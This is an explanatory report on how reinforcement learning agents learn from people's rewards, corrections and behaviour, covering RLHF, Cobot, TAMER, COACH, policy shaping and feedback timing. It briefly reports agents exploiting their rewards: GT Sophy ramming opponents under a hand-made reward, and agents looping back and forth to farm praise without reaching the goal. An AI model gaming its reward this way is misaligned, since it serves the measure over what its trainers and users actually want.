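# How reinforcement learning agents learn from ongoing interaction with people, in games and in use

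## What it means to learn from ongoing interaction with people

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act and rewarding what turns out well. People can write the rule that sets the rewards, judge samples of the agent's behaviour for pay, or interact with the agent as players, customers or co-workers while it learns from their reactions. This report is about the third arrangement. Most of the controlled experiments on it use games, while most of the data now comes from chat assistants and coding tools.

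### The vocabulary, in one small game

CerealBar is a two-player research game in which a leader types instructions and a follower carries them out on a board with cards. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022), Suhr and Artzi have a program play the follower. A simplified version of the game is enough to explain the basic terms. The follower stands at a fork, with a red card to the left and a blue card to the right. The leader has typed "take the red card", and the round ends when the follower picks up either card.

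The state is the situation at a given moment: where the follower stands, where the cards lie, what the instruction is. An action is one move, such as turning left or stepping forward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each action a probability in each state. After every action comes a reward, a number, which here is 1 for picking up the red card and 0 for anything else. Reaching either card takes three actions, so the reward comes late. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of waiting, and the discounted sum is the return:

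G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a red card on the third action gives a return of 0.9² = 0.81.

The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its current policy. Suppose the policy turns left 60% of the time and walks straight on after either turn. The value of the fork is then 0.6 × 0.81, or about 0.49. The advantage of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. Turning left has an advantage of about 0.32 and turning right one of about −0.49, so training makes the left turn more probable. Once the policy turns left 95% of the time, the expected return from turning left is still 0.81, but the value of the fork has risen to 0.77, so the advantage of turning left has dropped to 0.04.

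On-policy data come from the version of the agent now in training, and off-policy data come from any other source, such as last month's version or two humans playing each other. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, notes that people in that field use "on-policy" more loosely, for outputs from a closely related version of the same model. A contextual bandit is a problem in which only the immediate reward counts. The follower would face one if it could grab a card in a single move and every grab ended the round.

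A designer can write the reward for a simple choice at a fork in one line, but this soon becomes impossible as tasks get more complex. GT Sophy, Sony's racing agent for the game Gran Turismo, learned from a reward with eight hand-made components. A week before its first exhibition against top human drivers in July 2021, tests showed it crashing into opponents on purpose. Testers at the game's studio told the team that such driving would get the agent disqualified, and the engineers redesigned the reward and trained new agents within the week. The testers could recognise bad driving on sight, but Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) recounts that the engineers had no precise rules of sportsmanship to copy, since human stewards judge each contact in context from the replay.

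### Training on collected labels

When people can judge a behaviour but cannot specify it, a program can try to learn the reward from their judgements. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compares short segments of an agent's behaviour, and the system fits a reward function to that person's choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3, using a three-step method that became standard.

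1. About 40 contractors, whom the company chose with a screening test, wrote examples of good answers. GPT-3 learned to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. A second network, the reward model, learned to give the better answer of each pair the higher score.
3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO shifted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting far from the model of step 1.

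The reward model minimises, averaged over all the pairs,

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where x is the prompt, y₁ the answer the contractor preferred, y₂ the other one, r the score, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. A lead of one point amounts to a prediction that a contractor will prefer that answer 73% of the time. In step 3 the prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action, after which the episode ends, so this is a contextual bandit. No human takes part in it. The reward model stands in for them.

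This recipe differs from learning through ongoing interaction in two ways. First, the contractors were not the people who had typed the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that a contractor's reading of a prompt could differ from what its writer wanted. Second, the judgements are bought under contract. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as delivering weekly batches for six weeks, and puts the cost of doing this well in the hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Recipes have grown since 2022, and leading models now go through many rounds of training, much of it on tasks that a program can check, but companies still get human preferences largely by ordering and paying for them.

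### Three tests

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, define the alternative as improving models "through natural, continual exchanges with real users". That is the right idea, but "natural" is vague. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, use a much broader definition. They call reinforcement learning interactive whenever a human in the loop adjusts some part of the algorithm, even by contributing a hand-coded heuristic. A usable definition has to be more precise, and three tests settle most cases.

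- Purpose: the person acts for their own ends, and not as a paid labeller.
- Response: the signal is a reaction to what the current agent just did.
- Loop: the signal changes the agent's policy, and the changed agent meets people again.

The purpose test concerns what a signal is evidence of. A leader who wants the red card reacts to not getting it, whereas a labeller applies guidelines someone else wrote. The response test is close to a requirement for on-policy data, in that people should be reacting to mistakes the current agent makes. The loop test matters because an update can introduce a new mistake, which people will react to if the new version goes back to them.

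Each of these is a matter of degree. Even the three-step recipe involves some interaction, because most of its prompts came from customers trying an earlier version of the model on OpenAI's website, and steps 2 and 3 can be repeated with the newest model each time.

Someone who presses the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer came for their own reasons and is judging an answer they have just received, so the button seems to meet the conditions on purpose and response. But pressing it does nothing for the user. It is volunteer labelling, and most people skip it most of the time. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a rating someone chose to give probably marks a very good or a very bad answer, and that it needs a different weight from a rating given on request. A missing rating is even harder to interpret,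 since it can mean quiet agreement or nothing at all. Lambert observes that some companies train on feedback from everyday use while others only use it to compare models, so whether the button is part of a learning loop depends on the company.

"No, the left one" does better on the criterion of purpose, because the leader says it to get the card, not to train the follower. It also contains more information than a thumbs-down, because it gives a direction. *CueLearner* (2025) makes the general case for this kind of relative feedback, which shows how to improve an action without requiring the person to know the best one. But a follower can treat the correction as just the next instruction, turn round, fetch the red card, and make the same mistake tomorrow. That follower has obeyed the correction without learning from it, so it fails the loop test.

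A crowdworker whom researchers pay to play the leader seems much closer to a customer than to a labeller, if the pay is for playing and perhaps for winning. Such a worker types instructions in order to score and gets annoyed when the follower wanders off. The purpose test excludes labelling, and pay is only a rough sign of labelling. Still, the worker's stake in the game comes from the pay, so a paid player will put up with an agent that a customer would have abandoned after two rounds. In Suhr and Artzi's set-up, the leader can send positive and negative signals at any moment while the follower moves, and the follower goes through rounds of play and retraining, so the response and the loop are both strong.

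When raters watch recordings of live play, one person plays with the agent and another judges it. The Playhouse agents, which carry out people's requests in a simulated house, were trained this way. The rater can pause and mark the exact moment when things went wrong, which no player will do mid-game, but has to infer what the player wanted. If the recordings are fresh and the retrained agent returns to live players, this arrangement meets the loop criterion and partly meets the response criterion.

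Logs of old games between humans are among the sources furthest from ongoing interaction. *CB2* (2023), a platform for collaborative games of the CerealBar type, separates earlier work that learned from recorded human-human games from later work with live human feedback. The players in the recordings have real aims, but there is no agent for them to react to. Logs of an agent's own past dealings with people come closer, and companies have reason to prefer them to live updating for most commercial systems. *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Riezler, 2019) explains that updating on the spot is too slow for a live service and that companies want to test a new version before release. They also will not show customers an inferior output as an experiment, so the log holds only one output per input, the one the old system rated best. A learner that simply maximises the logged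 reward can then raise its score by making every logged output more probable, including the poor ones. Lawrence and Riezler normalise the probabilities to prevent this, so that a poor output can gain weight only at the expense of better ones, which lowers the score. Jin and colleagues themselves trained on old ChatGPT logs in which another model had rewritten the assistant's side, so by these tests their experiment is strong on users' having real aims and weak on the rest.

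### Steering without learning

Sony's coachable agents look at first like the best example of all. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained agents that change their style of play on request. The reward has a fixed part for the task and a weighted part for the styles:

r(s, a; θ) = r_task(s, a) + θ₁r₁(s, a) + … + θₙrₙ(s, a)

Each rᵢ rewards one style, such as fighting at close quarters or saving tyres, and the network takes the weights θ as part of its input. During training, the system draws the weights at random at the start of each episode, so the agent practises the whole range. After training, the user sets them.

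In 57,000 test battles in the action game Horizon Forbidden West, covering 20 styles and 19 enemies, the damage the agent did mostly matched the style requested. When asked to change weapon, it took 3.5 decisions on average to comply, at five decisions a second. Users can also choose how much to favour a style over winning. As the weight on close combat rises, the win rate can fall from nearly 1 to 0.4. In Gran Turismo, an agent told to spare its tyres or fuel can go up to 60% longer before a pit stop, but each lap takes two to three seconds longer.

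A player who steers such an agent acts for their own purpose and reacts to what it is doing, but the agent does not learn from the player. All its training took place in automated play before any user set a weight, and the player's request is an input that leaves the network unchanged. (The "coaching" in the title mostly refers to the designers' choice of rewards and practice scenarios.) Releasing an agent widely does not make it learn from players either. GT Sophy is a permanent feature of a game with millions of players, yet in Sony AI's account from July 2026, a researcher on the team still describes players and agent continuously learning from each other as something it "would be great to have".

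### The signals people give

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and classified human feedback along nine dimensions, including what the person intends by it, whether they give it deliberately, and whether it concerns something they saw or something they imagined. Five broad kinds are enough to start with. The first two rows below follow *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), which distinguishes evaluative feedback, about how well the agent did, from corrective feedback, about how to do better.

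| Signal | At the fork | What the learner can take from it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | The leader presses "bad" as the follower turns right | This behaviour was poor | What would have been better |
| Corrective | The leader takes over and turns the follower round | Which way to change the action | How bad the mistake was; whether the correction is itself the best move |
| Linguistic | "No, the left one" | The fault, the goal, sometimes a general rule | A number to train on |
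| Behavioural | The leader retypes the instruction, or fetches the card alone | The result did not serve the leader | Whether the agent erred, the instruction was unclear or the leader had a change of mind |
| A partner's play | The leader heads for the far cards and leaves the near ones | How a person acts beside this agent | Any verdict on the agent |

Behavioural signals can be more informative than the leader's retyping. *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (2021) swaps the roles, so that the program writes the instructions and a human follows them. The path the human takes shows what the instruction conveyed, which may differ from what it was written to convey. Riezler describes similar signals in translation services, where editing the output counts as negative feedback and copying it unchanged counts as positive.

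All five kinds need some translation before an algorithm can use them. Metz and colleagues write this translation as a function that takes the raw measurement and returns the stretch of behaviour the signal is about and a value for it. For a spoken complaint, the function might be a sentiment classifier. Most machine-learning work has assumed that a button press can serve directly as the reward, without translation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews the evidence against this assumption. People who train an agent judge an action against what the agent usually does, so someone who warmly approves a beginner's left turn may not react to the same turn an hour later, much as the turn's advantage fell from 0.32 to 0.04.

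## What a press of the reward or punishment button means

LambdaMOO is a text-based online world, founded in 1990, where people talk, move between rooms and type verbs to express feelings. In 2000, a program called Cobot was regularly present in its Living Room. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two people to each other, starting a round of word play known as a roll call, or staying silent. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot* how the program learned from residents which actions they liked. Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and a hug or a spank counted as a weaker signal of the same kind. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) adds that people had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from these actions. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi count Cobot among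 the first reinforcement learning agents with a human in the loop.

In five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every twenty actions. Of the 254 users who gave them, 218 responded 20 times or fewer, while User M responded 594 times. To keep frequent responders like M from dominating what Cobot learned, the team had it learn a separate policy for each user and mix the policies of whoever was in the room. For most users the policy stayed close to random choice, because they responded too rarely or had no firm preferences. M clearly liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for M learned to choose them 99% of the time.

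The average reward fell over the five months, so by the usual measure the experiment failed. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. LambdaMOO's users prized novelty, so an action that amused them in May could annoy them by August. People also stopped rewarding Cobot once it had learned their preferences. M and another devoted trainer, User S, both gave less feedback as Cobot came to behave the way they wanted. A falling total can therefore be a sign of success, even though the algorithm is designed to increase it.

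The commercial game Black & White (2001) gave a similar trainer's role to a much larger public. The player is a god who owns a giant animal, and strokes it to encourage behaviour or slaps it to discourage behaviour. A creature slapped for eating a villager could take the slap to mean that it shouldn't eat villagers, that it shouldn't eat villagers from that village, or that it ate at the wrong time. The game handles this ambiguity by fitting a decision tree to past strokes and slaps to find which features of an object go with each response.

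### Presses as ordinary reward

Cobot's algorithm took the presses as reward in the standard sense, a quantity to add up over time with a discount. This is the obvious thing to do, and a small example is enough to break it. An agent stands in a corridor, three steps from a goal that ends the episode. The trainer gives +1 for each step forward and 0 for a step back. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the goal returns

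1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71,

while stepping forward and back for ever returns

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

The agent that maximises its return never reaches the goal, although the trainer did nothing unreasonable. Punishing each step back with −1 would have prevented this, because the return from going back and forth would drop to about 0.53. But people tend to praise more than they blame, and Knox and Stone named the resulting failure the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

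One fix is to make the agent more short-sighted by lowering its discount factor, γ. When the agent is one step from the goal, entering it is worth 1 and turning back to continue the loop is worth γ / (1 − γ²), so the agent prefers the goal only if γ is below about 0.62. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, were the first to point out that everyone who had trained agents on human reward had discounted the future more heavily than is normal. Discount factors are seldom below 0.9 with programmed rewards, but Cobot used 0.7, and two systems for tasks with an end point used 0.75 and 0.9. The corridor is much simpler than those tasks, and some of the systems also had a programmed reward, but neither 0.75 nor 0.9 would be low enough to make the agent enter the goal in the corridor.

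The other fix is to stop the task from ending. If the goal sends the agent back to the start and the presses continue, walking forward earns +1 at every step, for a return of 10, compared with 5.26 for the loop. Knox and Stone found that this change reduced the problem in simple tasks and sometimes removed it, and it let them build the first agent that learned from human reward while looking far ahead. But the excess of praise caused problems again when the agent updated its estimates for nearby states more often than for distant ones, as learners in large environments have to.

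A more radical response is to stop summing the presses and treat each one as a comment on the action. The comment can be interpreted in at least three ways, which lead to different algorithms.

### A label for the action

A Tetris player who sees a piece drop into the wrong slot knows at once that the move was a mistake, long before the stack reaches the top. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) builds on this immediate judgment. If the trainer has already considered a move's consequences, the agent does not need to work them out again from delayed rewards. It can treat the button press as a label on the move and learn to predict those labels.

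Their system, TAMER, keeps a model Ĥ(s, a) of the press the trainer would give for action a in state s. In the Tetris version Ĥ is a weighted sum of features φ of the board, and a press of value h changes the weights w by

w ← w + α (h − Ĥ(s, a)) φ(s, a),

where α sets the size of the step. The agent then takes whichever action has the highest prediction. It looks no further ahead than that, which amounts to a discount factor of 0, so the corridor holds no trap for it. A step forward predicts 1, a step back predicts 0, and the agent walks to the goal. Nor does it need to try random moves. A trainer who keeps blaming a bad move will push its prediction below that of some other move, which the agent then tries. If there is no press, the model does not change, because the trainer may have looked away or gone home.

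In Knox and Stone (2009), nine people trained Tetris agents with two keys, and at least a quarter of them could not program. Knox and Stone told the non-programmers to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen of real training. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. The best self-learning programs of the time eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games to do so and had learned nothing in their first hundred. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further, and its performance then stayed at the same level.

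Tetris suits this reading unusually well because a move takes more than a second, so it is clear which move the press is about. In faster games, TAMER has to spread each press over the last few actions, as the next section discusses. The reading also depends on the trainer applying the same standard throughout. Knox and Stone suspected instead that trainers expect more of an agent as it improves, and they chose a learning method that could adapt to a changing standard, but they did not test the suspicion.

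### An estimate of the advantage

Eight years later a different team made that suspicion the basis of an algorithm. In the card game, the advantage of turning left shrank as the follower learned to do it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, propose that people's praise behaves in much the same way. Their algorithm, COACH, changes the parameters θ of the policy π after each press f by

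Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a | s).

The gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. The trainer's press sets the size of the step, and a press of the punishment button reverses its direction. Standard actor-critic algorithms have a second component, the critic, that estimates from experience how much better or worse things went than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer.

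The policy is guaranteed to converge to a local optimum if the presses equal, on average, the action's long-run value Q(s, a) minus any amount that depends only on the state. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), meets this condition because V(s) does not depend on the action. A generous trainer's feedback can also meet it, provided the generosity is the same for every action in a given state. The condition is hard to meet because the trainer would have to know both the long-run consequences of an action and the agent's current policy, and can only guess at the policy by watching.

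MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1, and taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. For one of them, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The robot first learned to follow a pink ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave +4 when it arrived, after which the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. When trained with TAMER for comparison, the robot learned the simpler behaviours but kept forgetting earlier lessons.

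TAMER forgets the right action because it treats each press as a label for the value it should have predicted. Suppose a burst of quick presses has taught the agent to predict 5 for standing still when it sees the ball, and that it predicts 3 for driving forward. The robot correctly stands still, and the trainer presses once for +1. Because 1 is lower than the predicted 5, TAMER lowers its estimate for standing still, perhaps to 2.6. That is below the 3 for driving forward, so the robot drives off. The team produced this failure on purpose and could do so consistently. Under COACH, any positive press makes the action more probable. The rest of the comparison is weaker evidence, since the only trainer was a co-author who deliberately used the teaching strategies that COACH was designed for.

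### Noisy evidence about the best action

Both methods so far use the size of the press. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, use only its direction, and assume that the trainer is sometimes wrong. Let C be the probability that any one press is correct, and suppose an action has received p positive and n negative presses. If the action is right, the probability of that record is proportional to Cᵖ(1 − C)ⁿ, and if it is wrong, to (1 − C)ᵖCⁿ. Starting from even odds and cancelling the common factors gives

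P(action is right) = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ), with d = p − n.

With C = 0.8 and d = 3, this is 0.512 / 0.520, or about 0.985. With C = 0.5 it is always one half, because such a trainer's feedback is no better than a coin flip. Griffith and colleagues used a stricter version in their experiments, in which every state has exactly one right action, so praise for one action also counts against the others.

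The agent also learns from the game's score, and it multiplies the probabilities from the two sources. If its experience in the game gives the left turn a probability of 0.3 and the presses give it 0.985, the combined probability is about 0.96 after rescaling. Three presses are enough to outweigh a moderate preference against the left turn, but presses from a trainer with C close to 0.5 would hardly change the probability.

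The tests used small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program in place of the trainer. Scores are on a scale where 0 is an agent that learns alone and 1 is the best possible score. When the trainer always responded and was always right, policy shaping reached 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the presses to the game's reward reached 0.54 and 0.11. When the trainer was right only 55% of the time, policy shaping in Pac-Man did about as well as learning alone, and adding the presses to the reward did clearly worse. When the trainer responded half the time and was right 80% of the time, the better method depended on the game. With sparse or faulty feedback, the agent that added presses to its reward could again get stuck in positive circuits. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost chased it off.

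A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work, objected that policy shaping still converts right and wrong labels into values by counting them. That is correct, but these values do not need retuning for each game, because the parameter C describes the teacher. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, policy shaping still helped, while the rival methods had almost no effect with their old settings.

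The formula's weak point is its assumption that each press is independent evidence. A trainer who has misunderstood the game will make the same mistake every time, so three presses contain no more information than one, and the correct figure is 0.8 instead of 0.985.

The same presses can have opposite effects depending on the reading:

| | Label (TAMER) | Advantage (COACH) | Evidence (policy shaping) |
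|---|---|---|---|
| One mild "good" after many strong ones | Can make the action less likely | Makes it more likely | Makes it more likely |
| Praise for a half-right action, later blame for the same action | The prediction follows the latest presses | The probability rises, then falls | The presses cancel, whatever their order |
| No press | No change | No change | No change, unless the designer gives silence a meaning |
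| Best case | Slow moves, a trainer with a steady standard | A trainer who praises progress and then eases off | An error-prone trainer and an agent with a score of its own |

### How people teach

Which reading is right depends on what trainers do. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake in a kitchen game. The players gave more praise than blame, even though a beginner gets most things wrong. In 2015, Mark Ho and colleagues asked whether trainers expect the learner to collect rewards or to understand rewards and punishments as messages about which actions are correct. In two experiments with virtual animals, the feedback fitted the message account better. Both results count against Cobot's method of adding up presses, and the kitchen result is also a problem for the advantage reading. Advantages average exactly zero when weighted by how often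 the policy takes each action. (At the fork in the card game, 0.6 × 0.32 and 0.4 × −0.49 cancel, apart from rounding.) A trainer who reported true advantages would therefore give as much blame as praise. COACH can tolerate a surplus of praise if it is the same for every action, but there is no reason to expect that it is.

The advantage reading predicts that trainers will praise an action by a poor agent and punish the same action by a good one. Cobot's users pressed less as it learned, which fits, but they may just have been bored or tired. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore looked for a change in the sign of the feedback, which tiredness cannot explain. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking through green ones, using a slider that ran from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog's moves were scripted. In the first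 two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group, and in the third round every dog took the same passable detour. On the first step of that detour, dogs that had behaved badly got +9.8 on average, passable dogs got −18.3 and good dogs got −10.8.

The sign does flip, so a press cannot be a fixed label for an action. This is the best evidence against the interpretations of a press used in TAMER and policy shaping. The scores do not match the advantage either. A dog that does what it always does has an advantage of zero, yet the passable dog got the most blame (although its score did not differ reliably from the good dog's). People seem to compare the dog both with what it did before and with what it ought to be doing by now. None of the three formulas has a term for the second standard. Michael Littman, a co-author of COACH, told Scallan (2026), in *From teaching machines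 to teaching people*, that the problems that drew him to reinforcement learning in the 1980s, such as what it means to get feedback, are still hard. He said neural networks have made them "more solved in a practical sense" but not better understood.

#### What silence means

TAMER and COACH both ignore silence. Robert Loftin and colleagues argued that this wastes information, because trainers differ in when they keep quiet, and built a model that learns each trainer's habits. A trainer who mainly gives praise might stay silent after 10% of correct moves and 80% of mistakes. If correct moves and mistakes are equally likely beforehand, this trainer's silence means a mistake with probability 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.89. Silence from a trainer who mainly scolds would mean approval. Only the evidence reading accommodates this naturally, since silence can enter the formula as another observation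 with its own reliability.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 volunteers watch recordings of Pac-Man and press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The volunteers pressed neither key 30% of the time. Agents learned best when the program counted this silence as approval, even when the experimenters had told volunteers that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better. Telling volunteers that silence would count as approval made their feedback less useful. The average score on the harder board fell from 413 to 371, about what a simulated teacher achieved.

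The experiment cannot establish that silence means approval, because the recordings showed fairly competent play. When Cederborg and colleagues labelled every recorded action "good", the agent also did better than when they labelled every action "bad". Treating every action in a recording of decent play as good is therefore a sound policy whether or not the viewer approves. The same rule might well fail if the player were a beginner.

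The study's second result is more secure. Without special instructions, the volunteers taught better than the simulated teacher, with average scores of 462 against 444 on one board and 413 against 372 on the other. The simulated teacher marked every departure from one winning route as a mistake, while people accepted any sensible route. This supports the plain formula, which evaluates each action separately, over the stricter version, which assumes a single right action per state.

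#### Thumbs or marks out of ten

Anyone interpreting a press must also decide how much to trust the size of the reward or punishment. Researchers have mostly preferred a simple choice between good and bad because they expect finer scales to add noise. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) had 90 online workers judge 200 clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers chose between good and bad, and the other half gave scores from 0 to 10. The workers did not know that the last 100 clips were the same as the first 100.

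People who chose between good and bad repeated their earlier rating 76% of the time. Those who gave marks out of ten repeated the exact mark only 25% of the time, but came within two points of it 78% of the time. The two-point allowance is less generous than it sounds, because random marks would fall within it about 40% of the time, while random choices between good and bad would match 50% of the time. Standards also drifted. For 74 of the 90 workers, the average rating moved by more than about a tenth between the two halves, usually upwards, although the robot's behaviour was identical. This is a particular problem for TAMER, whose model treats each rating as accurate.

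Yu and colleagues also measured how closely the ratings followed the quantity behind each reading, which is a normalised action value for TAMER, the advantage for COACH, and the rank of the action for policy shaping. Marks out of 10 and thumbs did equally well on all three. The test compared the two kinds of rating, so it does not show which reading is best. In training, the finer scale helped only after the marks were filtered. One person may give a 7 for good work and another for bad, so the filter sorted each worker's marks separately into a high group and a low group, and gave more weight to the clearer cases. TAMER agents trained on the filtered marks scored 4.2 points higher than agents trained on thumbs, on a scale from −50 to 14. Agents trained on the raw marks did no better than those trained on thumbs.

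#### Presses that are not about the last action

The kitchen game also produced behaviour that fits none of the three readings. Players could attach a reward to a particular object. Under the rules, this was feedback on what the robot had just done with the object, but many players used it to point at what the robot should pick up next. An algorithm that credits such a reward to the previous action learns something false about that action, and a larger reward makes the error worse. Players also seem to have used praise to encourage the robot, which may partly explain why they gave so much of it. Praise given only as encouragement contains no information about the action.

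Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate button for encouragement. Cederborg and colleagues report that this made people less inclined to use the reward button to encourage the robot, so the remaining rewards came closer to what the algorithm assumed. Thomaz and Breazeal also made the robot respond to punishment by trying to return to the state before its mistake, which gave the player an immediate sign of how it had interpreted the press.

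## Matching late and sparse feedback to the right action

Even when a trainer means to judge what the agent has just done, the algorithm has to work out which action the feedback refers to. That is easy in Tetris but not with the wheeled robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained, because the robot takes between 6 and 24 further actions in the roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds that people take to react.

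Feedback comes late partly because of reaction time and partly because people often wait to see how a move turns out. They also judge stretches of behaviour more readily than single steps. A leader in CerealBar may not know whether a left turn was a mistake until the follower has walked on for a while. In a fast game, people also give no feedback on most actions. In the bowling experiment described below, trainers pressed a button about once every 25 actions.

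### Subtracting the reaction time

The simplest remedy is to assume every press is late by the same amount and move it back by that much. MacGlashan and colleagues moved each press back six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses an interface that should make the delay steadier. The trainer keeps the mouse over a scale, and the mouse's position gives a score at every moment, so the trainer doesn't have to decide when to press. *GUIDE* moves the scores back by 2 seconds in a bowling game and by 1 second in two maze games.

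Zhang and colleagues got those figures by trying the system on themselves, then applied them to all 50 participants, which is a weakness because people differ. In the faster of the two maze games, a version of hide-and-seek, participants with quicker reflexes trained better agents. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these participants' scores lined up better with the actions they were judging. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that performance can suffer greatly when the assumed delays do not match the trainer's real ones. It adds that nobody had established which method works best, or how much solving the problem matters.

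The delay also varies within one person. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied people who supervise a simulated vehicle and take over when it drives badly. Some takeovers came late because the supervisor reacted too slowly. In other cases, the supervisor saw the mistake developing and seems to have waited to see whether the vehicle would recover. Zhu and colleagues expect this waiting to increase as the agent improves and people come to trust it, which would make a delay measured at the start of training wrong by the end.

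### Spreading a press over a window

If the delay varies, the algorithm can share a press among recent actions, in proportion to the chance that each is the one the trainer meant. TAMER already did this in fast tasks. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, combined the idea with a neural network that sees only the game's screen. For an action that lasts from time t₁ to t₂ and a press at time t, the weight is

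w = P(t − t₂ ≤ delay ≤ t − t₁),

the probability that a press with a typical delay would land where this one did. They assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds are equally likely. The game runs at about 20 actions a second, so each action in the window gets a weight of 0.05 / 3.8, or about 0.013, and one press covers some 76 actions.

The network then learns to predict the press h by minimising w(Ĥ(s, a) − h)² for each action separately. The original TAMER instead fitted the weighted sum of the predictions to the press. If two actions shared a press of +1 equally, predictions of 2 and 0 would fit it perfectly, whereas Deep TAMER pulls both towards 1. Warnell and colleagues thought this was closer to what trainers intend. However, it also pulls the prediction for an irrelevant action towards the full value of any press that happens close to it in time, and the method relies on later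 presses to correct this. An irrelevant action will occur near both positive and negative presses, so its prediction should settle somewhere in between.

Because presses are scarce, the program stores each one with its window and trains on it repeatedly. It updates from this store every ten actions, much more often than anyone presses.

The test was the Atari game Bowling, where leading reinforcement learning programs of the time scored between 35 and 70 points out of 270 after days of training. Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, with about 1,000 feedback presses. On average, the agents passed the trainers' mean score after 7 minutes and a professional games tester's by the end. Six of the nine trainers finished with an agent that played better than they did. Nine other people trained agents with the original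 TAMER on the same screen images and got no useful play from it. However, that algorithm's simple linear model probably could not handle images, so its failure is not evidence about how best to divide the credit for a press among the agent's actions.

In a smaller comparison, eight more trainers used a delay distribution designed for plain reaction time, which peaks at 0.28 seconds, and their agents did worse. Trainers waited to see how many pins fell before pressing, so their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. The flat distribution puts 53% of its weight on that interval, while the reaction-time distribution puts less than 1% there. The best window therefore depends on when the result becomes visible as well as how fast people react, so designers have to find it again for each new game.

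### Letting credit fade

COACH, the algorithm that treats a press as an estimate of the advantage, adds an eligibility trace to its fixed delay. The trace e is a running total of the gradients of recent actions, and it shrinks by a factor λ at every step:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s)
θ ← θ + α f e

A press f then changes the probability of all recent actions at once, the latest ones most. MacGlashan and colleagues kept two traces. The +1 and −1 buttons used λ = 0.95, which halves an action's share of the credit in about half a second. The +4 button used λ = 0.9999, which takes nearly four minutes to halve it. One +4 on arrival could therefore teach the robot to drive to the cylinder, because it also reinforced the whole approach behind the pink ball. The design is appealing because the trainer can decide how far back the feedback applies by choosing a button.

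*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapts COACH to a neural network that takes the Minecraft screen as input. This version, Deep COACH, sets λ to 0.35, so the previous action gets 35% as much credit as the latest one, and the action before it gets 12%. The program stores windows of play instead of keeping one continuous trace. Each window ends with a feedback press and covers at most ten actions, never reaching past the previous press. The program replays these windows in batches of 16 and recomputes the trace each time. Because the policy has changed since the window was recorded, the program multiplies each action's gradient by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when recorded.

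Two other design choices were meant to help the trainer. The agent always takes its most probable action, although the theory calls for random sampling, because people find an erratic agent hard to judge. The algorithm also keeps the action probabilities close to equal, so that a few presses can change which action is most probable. Arumugam and colleagues reasoned that trainers would give up if they saw no effect from their feedback.

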